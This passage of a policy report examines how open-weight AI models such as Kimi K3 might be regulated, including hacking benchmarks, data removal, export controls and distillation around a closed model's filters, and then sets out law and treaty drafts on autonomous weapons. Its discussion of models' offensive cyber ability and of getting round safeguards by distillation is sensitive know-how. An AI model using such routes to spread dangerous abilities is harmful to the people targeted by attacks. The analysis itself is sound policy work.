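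A power to withdraw a model, like the European Commission's, does little once the weights are public. Officials could have the original download page taken down, but K3's weights take up only 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Forkast notes that people can copy them to other sites and run them offline. Licensing therefore suits open weights better than a power to block, because blocking a model even a day after its weights are published is too late.

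Someone could steal the weights of a model that its developer never meant to release and post them online. A release rule would not apply because the developer never released the model, so only rules about security during internal use could help.

### How far behind are open models?

The gap between closed and open models limits how much time an American rule could gain, and the size of the gap depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model first reaching a score and an open one matching it. The table also uses Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which gives the British institute's estimates.

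| What the estimate compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| General scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General scores, Amazon's Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI's general index, average gap, September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| British institute, start of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| British institute, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

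Models released a few months apart can still differ greatly in ability. In the July test, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated network, while the best American models reached 28.5 with their safeguards off. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven. But one success in ten is enough for a criminal who can keep trying against small, poorly defended companies. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack.

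These figures compare only released models. The best open models are further behind the strongest models that exist, because the leading laboratories have not released some of their models.

### Taking the hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro was getting steadily better at hacking during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in later training exercises. Before the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

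It then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by an attacker. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for the two other models.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
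|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the new model still gained nearly 48 points on K3, compared with the 57 it would have gained without the removal. Most of the ability seems to come from being good at programming. An exploit is a program, and finding a flaw to exploit takes the same careful reading of code as finding one to fix. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model on hacking material, which is easy to find.

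Removing data might work better against biological weapons, since a programming assistant doesn't need most of virology. For hacking, Moonshot's result suggests that a law requiring developers to remove the dangerous material would achieve less than lawmakers intended. A law requiring measurement of the model's remaining hacking ability would be more useful, because officials would learn the result before the model was published.

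The 81% should be treated with some caution, because tests like this vary enormously in difficulty. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but in the government test it did not achieve the same kind of control with any of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. The best closed models achieved it with about 20 of them.

Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. An attacker could also have used DeepSeek's model, which scored higher. So this one release probably added little danger. But comparing each release with existing models sets no upper limit on danger. If every developer may publish whatever is slightly worse than the best closed model, the abilities anyone can download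 will keep rising about three months behind the frontier, however dangerous the frontier becomes.

### What can one country do about another country's model?

A law can bind a foreign company that has customers or assets where the law applies. Moonshot sells access to its models, so California or the EU could in principle fine the company if it met their thresholds. But collecting a fine from a company in Beijing would be hard, and Moonshot could stop selling in those markets while its weights stayed online.

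Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". Chips, cloud services and hosting are the obvious candidates.

Chip controls affect only models that a company has not yet trained. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, found that weak chipmaking equipment leaves China with weaker chips and lagging models. It also found that China lawfully buys advanced chips in large volumes. A July 2026 analysis in Lawfare argues that the controls have not opened a lasting gap, which fits the shrinking lag in the table. The lag might have shrunk faster without the controls, but nobody can test this.

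A Chinese laboratory could get around the chip rules by using a cloud service to rent time on Nvidia chips in another country. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how American controls have expanded to cover such remote computing. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences for advanced chips that data centres will use to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This rule does not cover a data centre in China that runs on Chinese chips.

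Few people can run K3 themselves, because its weights alone require 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most users therefore go through a hosting company, and the US government can give orders to American ones. In September, Lawfare reported that the administration was considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban and decided against it.

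Making hosts liable would stop a good deal of casual misuse, but also nearly all legitimate use. It would do much less to stop a criminal gang that could rent 18 chips abroad. Requiring hosts to screen for attacks, while letting them keep offering the model, would block less legitimate use.

China's government is best placed to stop the release of a Chinese model. In July, President Xi Jinping called for the world to "encourage open source and openness", but in the same speech he called for security and controllability. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. An agreement that persuaded China to test models for hacking ability before publishing them would do more to reduce the risk from models like K3.1 Pro than any American rule on hosting.

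### Distillation and the compute threshold

Distillation makes the release of a hosted model harder to undo. Another company can open many accounts, send the model carefully chosen questions, keep the best answers and train its own model on them. If it then publishes the weights, some of the hosted model's abilities become permanently available without the original filters.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. The timing limits how much Moonshot could have gained, because the June shutdown meant that Fable had been on general sale for less than three weeks when K3 appeared on 16 July. K3's scores do fit the accusation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 came close to Fable on popular tests, while the government testers found it far behind on hacking.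 Fable's safeguards block many hacking requests, so a company copying its answers would have had few hacking answers to copy. If that explains the gap, good filters on a closed model also slow the spread of its most dangerous abilities.

Distillation is a standard technique and not illegal in itself, although Anthropic and OpenAI restrict it in their terms of service. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that the alleged misconduct is fraudulent access and chip smuggling, neither of which depends on open weights. This is right about what is to blame, and it suggests that one remedy is to check who opens accounts. But the harm is harder to reverse when the copier publishes the distilled model's weights.

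A distilled model can also stay below the compute threshold, as can a model with a more efficient design. Moonshot reports that K3's new architecture gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute. If that holds generally, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need 4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold in the American state laws. Two more improvements of that size would reduce it to 6.4 × 10^24, which is also below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

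### Would a ban on publishing weights survive in court?

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, which stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. A ban on publishing weights therefore raises the questions of whether weights are speech and whether the government has followed a fair enough procedure.

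People who answer yes to the first question start with a case about encryption. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let the mathematician Daniel Bernstein share an encryption program. Lawfare recounts that a federal district court held that the program's source code was speech, as was the academic paper describing it. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, so Bernstein's victory is not a binding precedent.

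Modern defenders rely more on models' output. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and shape a model's guardrails. On this argument, banning the weights would resemble banning a printing press. Another essay in Lawfare calls language models "pure speech". Under that view, a court would apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

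On the other side, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes weights from source code. Programmers read source code and learn from it, whereas weights are a huge list of numbers that work as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a safety law can restrict weights "because of what they do", whatever they express. Courts have accepted this reasoning even for code that people can read. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban targeted what the program did.

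On this reasoning, a narrow ban has a fair chance of surviving in court. If it covered only models that testers had shown could break into well-defended hospital networks, for example, the government could point to a function that has nothing to do with opinions. A ban on releasing the weights of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations would be much harder to defend, since it would cover many models that nobody had shown to be dangerous. Foreign releases also weaken the government's case, because a judge may well ask what an American ban achieves if people can download an equally capable Chinese model.

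The procedure for restricting releases matters even if weights are not speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but still describes restrictions on open releases as an administrative prior restraint. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are protected, and argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections built in regardless.

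*Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship, shows what such protections can look like. The censor had to decide within a short fixed time, and could ban a film only by going to court and proving its case. The court then had to rule promptly. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would do badly by this standard, because it can last 45 days before a judge examines the evidence, and the developer has to bring the lawsuit. Anthropic's draft comes closer, since Commerce would have to persuade a judge first. The Supreme Court has been less demanding about permit systems that ignore content, so the government would argue that a test of hacking ability ignores content.

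### What open weights are good for, and who exempts them

No government can abruptly cut off a model running on a customer's own machines, which makes open weights both dangerous and valuable. Customers lost Fable overnight in June when the Commerce Department's order took it offline. Lawfare's July analysis noted that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, was afterwards advising customers to use open models so that they could "control their fate".

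Open models also put pressure on prices. Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. It cites people whom the large companies would probably never have served, such as a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal. Such models are tiny, however, and a rule limited to dangerous abilities would not cover them. The better argument against a ban is that it would remove the open models that compete with the most expensive closed ones. Just Security adds that stopping American open-weight work would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

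Truth on the Market argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive security tools can spread widely. With an open model, a hospital can search its own software for flaws without sending the code to another company. This helps only if the hospital repairs the flaws faster than attackers find them, and small organisations are often slow to make repairs. *Responsibility follows control* (2026) accepts that the best argument for restricting a release is that it cannot be undone, but still calls for extraordinary evidence before anyone blocks one.

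The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, so the largest open models are not exempt. The three American state laws have no exemption for open weights. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a US rule of January 2025 put export controls on the weights of some closed models but not on published ones. The government began rescinding the rule that May. Extending such controls to open models would make developers check every person who downloads one, which Just Security says would destroy open access while doing little about misuse within the US.

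The Trump administration's framework for testing models before release also leaves out open-weight models, after an industry campaign, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. This is backwards, because a company can switch off a closed model after release, but nobody can switch off an open-weight one. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would require the same safety testing of every model, wherever it comes from.

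A waiting period would make such testing possible without a ban. A law could require developers to host a model for 60 or 90 days before publishing its weights. Moonshot hosted both K3 and K3.1 Pro for less than two weeks before the weights were due, and the British and American testers published their results on K3 only four days before its deadline. With a longer wait, researchers and small companies would get the weights somewhat later, but testers would have time for more than a preliminary assessment. Software companies could also use the hosted model to find and repair flaws before attackers had a copy without filters.

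## What limits on autonomous weapons are already in force?

No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, but governments scheduled talks on such a treaty in Geneva for 16–20 November, according to *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026). The current limits come from the general laws of war and from rules that armed forces set for themselves. Anthropic also tried to impose a limit by contract, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a security risk.

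### What the laws of war ask of a commander

International humanitarian law, the body of rules that governs conduct in war, applies to every weapon. Its main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts versions of its core rules as binding custom.

The rule of *distinction* allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. It protects civilians, as well as soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The commander, not the drone, is responsible for following the rule, and must not launch a weapon that cannot distinguish targets from civilians well enough in the place where it will be used.

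Suppose a group of autonomous drones recognises 95% of tanks, mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, and attacks everything it classifies as a tank (the numbers are invented).

| Place | Tanks present | Civilian vehicles present | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert front line | 20 | 20 | 19 | 0.2 |
| Road crowded with refugees | 2 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 10 |

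The drones run the same software in both places. The attack is probably lawful in the desert, but on the road the drones would attack about five civilian vehicles for every tank, and a commander who knew the error rate could hardly claim to be aiming at tanks.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for this comparison. A commander can picture the scene if the drone will strike within a minute, but has to predict it if the drone will search for six hours. A tank alone in a field at noon may be parked beside a clinic at four. Software can help by blocking strikes near a clinic on its map, but it is much less likely to detect that the enemy unit has begun to withdraw and that destroying the tank would no longer gain much.

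The rule on *precautions* requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Calling off an attack is straightforward if the commander can recall the drone, but if jamming has cut the radio link, the drone has to stop by itself. A careful commander would therefore restrict the area, the flight time and the types of target, so that the judgement made at launch is still sound when the drone fires.

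States disagree about whether these rules are enough. The United States has long argued that they are, because they impose duties on people, whatever weapon they use. It also argues that a well-tested machine may kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. States that want a treaty reply that nobody can properly judge an attack when a machine will choose its time, place and target. They also worry about accountability, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. If a commander reasonably trusted a tested weapon and it destroyed a school bus, a court might be unable to convict anyone.

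The refugee road example partly supports both positions. Existing law already forbids that attack, but proving a violation would require evidence of the drones' error rate and of what the commander knew about it, and the attacker holds it.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review is the closest thing in the laws of war to testing an AI model before release. It should stop a weapon that nobody can aim at a particular target.

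A review works less well for a weapon whose accuracy depends on its surroundings. Reviewers who tested the drones only in the desert would learn little about their accuracy on the road, and a software update could change the results in both places. The state also reviews its own weapon, with no outside inspector and no duty to publish the findings. Only a minority of states are known to carry out such reviews systematically.

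### What US policy requires

The United States is not bound by Article 36, but its own policy requires legal reviews. The main document is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023 as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". It works more like licensing inside the department:

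1. Before formal development, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check the design, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review.
2. Before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three decide again. They need evidence from realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures, and a full legal review.
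3. If the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon goes through both stages again.
4. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole process.

Early research needs no approval, because formal development begins only after a preliminary design review. The directive also exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review. The examples in the table are illustrative.

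| Weapon | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a ship an officer has selected | No | A person chose the target, so the missile is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down a salvo of missiles while a sailor supervises | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects |
| Jammer that disables enemy drones by itself | No | It applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects |
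| Drone that searches an area for any tank of one model | Yes | A model of tank is too general to count as a selected target |
| Gun that fires at people approaching a base without an operator's decision | Yes | The exemption for defending bases covers only objects |
| Program that breaks into enemy computers by itself | No | The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities |

The directive requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the phrase, but its other requirements partly clarify it. Trained operators must understand the weapon, see its status and be able to switch functions off. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Nobody has to approve each strike, so a commander who understood the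 drone in the fourth row and limited it to one valley for one hour could probably satisfy the directive.

That flexibility makes sense for a ship's crew facing 20 missiles at once, but it also lets the officials who apply the phrase decide what it requires. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the reviews to be transparent and waivers to be rare. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

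A weapon can also avoid senior review even if the person overseeing it does very little. Suppose a targeting program proposes 180 targets an hour to one officer, who has 20 seconds for each. The system counts as semi-autonomous as long as the officer keeps control over the selection, even if they approve every target. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, sees too much trust in such systems as a bigger danger than killer drones. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* summarises his concern as "generals over-trusting their dashboards".

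CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons to strike them. This would close a gap for fully automatic systems, but a hurried officer would still count as a human operator. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to set a minimum decision time for autonomous lethal engagements. This would address rushed decisions more directly, but it would need an exception for missile defence, where a 30-second delay could result in the loss of a ship.

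### The directive is due to change

The department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered it to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the new text.

The memorandum could make the update either looser or stricter. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment of AI. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service.

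Funding may matter more than the wording of the rules. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the budget request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that work to set it up is under way. If this expansion produces dozens of new designs a year, three very senior officials will struggle to review each one twice. The department would then have good reason to widen the exemptions or use the waiver more often.

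### China's narrow ban

China has proposed something that sounds stricter. In 2022 it submitted a working paper to the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty through which states discuss autonomous weapons. The paper called for a ban on "unacceptable" systems and gave them five characteristics:

- enough lethal force to kill;
- no human intervention or control during the whole mission;
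- no way for anyone to stop the weapon once it has started;
- indiscriminate killing, whatever the conditions or targets;
- an ability to learn by itself and develop beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five, as the paper appears to require, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want. Adding an abort command would exempt the tank-hunting drone. China could support this ban while building nearly every weapon that worries its critics. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, so two governments can both promise to ban them and mean very different things.

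### Would Congress make human control a law?

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June, three days after the president's memorandum. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it by then.

The bill would write the directive's two-stage review into statute, so that the department could no longer abandon it on its own authority. It leaves out the deputy secretary's waiver from its review section and adds several rules:

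- A designated commander must be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and must have "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".
- The weapon must keep records of its target data, its decision logic and what the operators did.
- Automatic defences for bases and crewed ships lose their exemption from review if they would fire in densely populated areas.
- An uncrewed weapon that loses contact must not attack targets that no operator had previously selected.
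- The department may not use AI to remove a human from the chain of decisions on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons.

The records would help most in the refugee road case, because investigators could reconstruct what the commander knew. The rule on lost contact would disadvantage the military most. CSIS observes that most drones become useless when jamming cuts their link, which is the main reason armies want drones that can continue without one.

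The rule may be weaker than it looks, because it lets the weapon attack "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator selected beforehand. An operator who chose "tanks" before launch could argue that the drone was free to find tanks on its own. Congress could prevent this by allowing only individual targets and specific groups, such as one particular column of vehicles.

The nuclear clause follows a 2023 bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu that would have barred federal spending on using AI to launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress.

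### Can a supplier's contract do the job?

Anthropic's contract terms were stricter than the directive. The company signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

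In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also cover defence contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work.

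The Pentagon makes the serious argument that voters can remove a president whose armed forces behave badly, but not a software supplier. A unit that depends on Claude also needs to know that the supplier won't cut it off during a battle. The June memorandum made this general policy by telling agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that US forces rely on.

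However, allowing "any lawful use" rules out only what the law already forbids. The laws of war do not forbid autonomous weapons as such, and the department can rewrite its own directive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the rejection of Anthropic's terms as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The department could have dropped the contract and hired another company, but it took the much harsher step of labelling Anthropic a security risk.

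Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk.

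Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

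A win would protect companies from punishment for refusing, but the Pentagon could still buy from a supplier that accepts its terms. Suppliers also struggle to enforce the limits they keep. OpenAI planned to use classifiers to check how the Pentagon used its models. A source quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* said the classifiers could not confirm that a human had reviewed a decision to attack, and would not be allowed to block an action the government considered legal.

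Transformer adds that the AI companies object to autonomous weapons only because they think the technology isn't ready. A limit based on that view would end once the supplier decided the technology was ready.

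## What would the proposed treaty on autonomous weapons forbid?

A treaty would bind a government whichever supplier it bought from, and would not lapse when the technology improved. States have spent three years working on a possible text in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS). In September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a report with a "set of elements" for an instrument. Those elements came from a draft that the chair revised repeatedly. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gives a good idea of what a treaty might contain, but the September report is a better guide to what the United States and Russia would accept.

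### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

The December draft covers any integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon is still covered if someone chooses the type of target in advance, so a drone that an officer has set to search for tanks counts as autonomous. The definition also includes weapons that only damage objects or injure people, despite the word "lethal" in the official name.

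The July 2024 draft covered a weapon that "can select and engage a target" after activation, as quoted by Article 36 (2024), a British group that campaigns for a treaty. Adding "identify" arguably narrows the definition, because a weapon must now do all three things by itself. Suppose an analyst marks 20 vehicles on a map as enemy tanks, and a drone decides which of them to strike and when. The new definition might not cover that drone, because a person identified the targets.

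The September text has a revised definition. Before the group adopted it, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stated for the record how the group had agreed to read it, according to a United Nations transcript. Under that reading, whether a weapon meets the definition depends on what it can do. The group did not adopt proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A gun with an automatic mode therefore counts even if its crew normally fires it by hand.

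In den Bosch also distinguished weapons used against a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as one formation, from weapons that choose their own targets within a class, which makes them autonomous. The HALO Act leaves this point open, but on the chair's reading "tanks" would be a class and one column of tanks would be a group.

### What the draft bans and what it limits

Many supporters of a treaty favour a *two-tier approach*, which bans some autonomous weapons outright and regulates the rest. The December draft takes this form. Its first tier would prohibit:

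- using weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with the laws of war;
- using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as those laws require;
- attacking civilians or civilian objects with autonomous weapons.

The treaty would also forbid states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply, except the few they need for training and developing countermeasures.

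Existing law already forbids most of what the treaty would forbid, including the attack on the refugee road. The main gain is that a state could breach the treaty just by building an indiscriminate drone, even if no one launched it.

The second tier applies to every autonomous weapon that the first does not ban.

| Subject | What states should do under the December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Targets | Limit the types of target and restrict use to "military objects" |
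| Duration | Limit how long the weapon operates |
| Area | Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter |
| Number of attacks | Limit how many the weapon can carry out by itself |
| Human supervision | Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and have a human assess the legal obligations |
| Changes during a mission | Prevent the weapon from significantly altering its mission by itself, for example through machine learning |
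| Stopping the weapon | Ensure that people can switch it off in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself |

The draft sets no figures for any of these limits. A single number would make little sense, because an hour is more than enough for a ship's gun but too short for an underwater drone guarding a strait. Without figures, though, an army could set a perimeter 200 kilometres wide, let its drones operate for a week and still claim to have followed the guidance. The draft also uses "should" for these measures, which in a treaty normally expresses a recommendation.

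The United States and Russia weakened the text further in September. Their diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors on the last day of the talks, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing a Washington Post investigation. They removed a requirement that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethics, and a rule that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that references to design and development were also removed. A French delegate later said that limits on a weapon changing its own mission were missing as well, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

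The two governments' opposition to human review is understandable, because a weapon would no longer be autonomous if a person had to check every target before an attack. Removing predictability is harder to defend, because a commander can't limit the effects of a weapon without a fair idea of what it will do.

The adopted text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and Human Rights Watch considers it a sufficient basis for negotiations. But states disagree on what they accepted. Türkiye stated for the record that "must" only reflects obligations each state already has, and that "control" does not mean constant, direct control of a weapon.

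### What the Red Cross and campaigners would add

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war and promotes the laws of war, also thought the draft was good enough to start negotiations. But the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes two additions.

The first would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ban would also cover any weapon whose *target profile*, the pattern that sets off an attack, represents a person. A drone that looks for the shape and heat of a tank would not be banned merely because there are people inside the tank.

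The second addition would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The laws of war also allow attacks on civilian objects that the enemy is using for military purposes, but these can become civilian again very quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. According to the ICRC, earlier drafts contained this limit, but the group's July 2026 draft did not.

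The ICRC supports the ban on targeting people mainly because a weapon would have to recognise when a soldier was wounded or surrendering. It struggles to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It also worries that police forces would use them, and that criminals and armed groups would acquire them.

The treaty could make drones much less useful to armies. If jamming cut the link to a drone, the drone would be allowed to keep attacking tanks but not infantry. A drone that attacks every human shape would also kill the deserters and refugees who cross closed border zones, where an army might argue for using such drones because anyone who approaches is probably an enemy soldier.

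The ICRC has also called since 2021 for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The December draft's rule on effects that nobody can anticipate would largely achieve this, so in August the ICRC asked states to keep both that rule and the requirement of predictability. About a week later, the states dropped the predictability requirement.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants new law that keeps humans in control of the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2021), a founding member, proposed a similar two-tier plan that would ban weapons that target people or operate without "meaningful human control", and require such control over all others. This could go further than the ICRC's additions. A drone that reliably found military radars would satisfy the ICRC's limit on targets, but might still not meet the requirement for human control if its commander had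 no real say over when and where it attacked.

The phrase "meaningful human control" is vague, which makes it easy to support and hard to apply. The coalition has also made more precise requests, such as asking the expert group in March to turn the draft's section on legal reviews, testing and training into requirements (Stop Killer Robots, *Box IV*, 2026).

### Four weapons under the two texts

The table applies the December draft to four weapons, first as it stands and then with the ICRC's two additions.

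| Weapon | December 2025 draft | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits |
| Loitering munition that circles until it detects a radar, then dives into it | Allowed within limits, if it can avoid civilian radars | Allowed only against military radars |
| Drone that follows and strikes a vehicle its operator has chosen | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
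| Drone that finds and attacks people by itself | Allowed only if its use can comply with the laws of war | Banned, including its development |

The ship's gun is the easiest case because it covers a small area for a short time, the crew can switch it off, and the missiles it shoots at carry no people. The ICRC's version would restrict the gun more if the crew also set it to fire at speedboats. An ordinary speedboat is a civilian object until someone uses it for an attack, so a person would have to decide whether it was being used that way.

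The difficult target for the loitering munition is an airport radar that also sends data to an air-defence network. Existing law may allow the army to attack it if the attack is proportionate. Under the ICRC's version, a person would have to choose the radar as a target, because only its use makes it military.

The drone that follows a chosen target stays outside both texts, even if the operator has chosen a person. The ICRC's ban covers only autonomous weapons, so it would not stop killings by drones whose operators pick each victim. The drone's status could change if it lost a truck behind a building and locked on to a similar one, because it would then have selected a target by itself. Under the chair's reading in September, a drone that is able to select and attack targets by itself counts as autonomous even while an operator is choosing its targets. A software update could add that ability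 to thousands of drones overnight.

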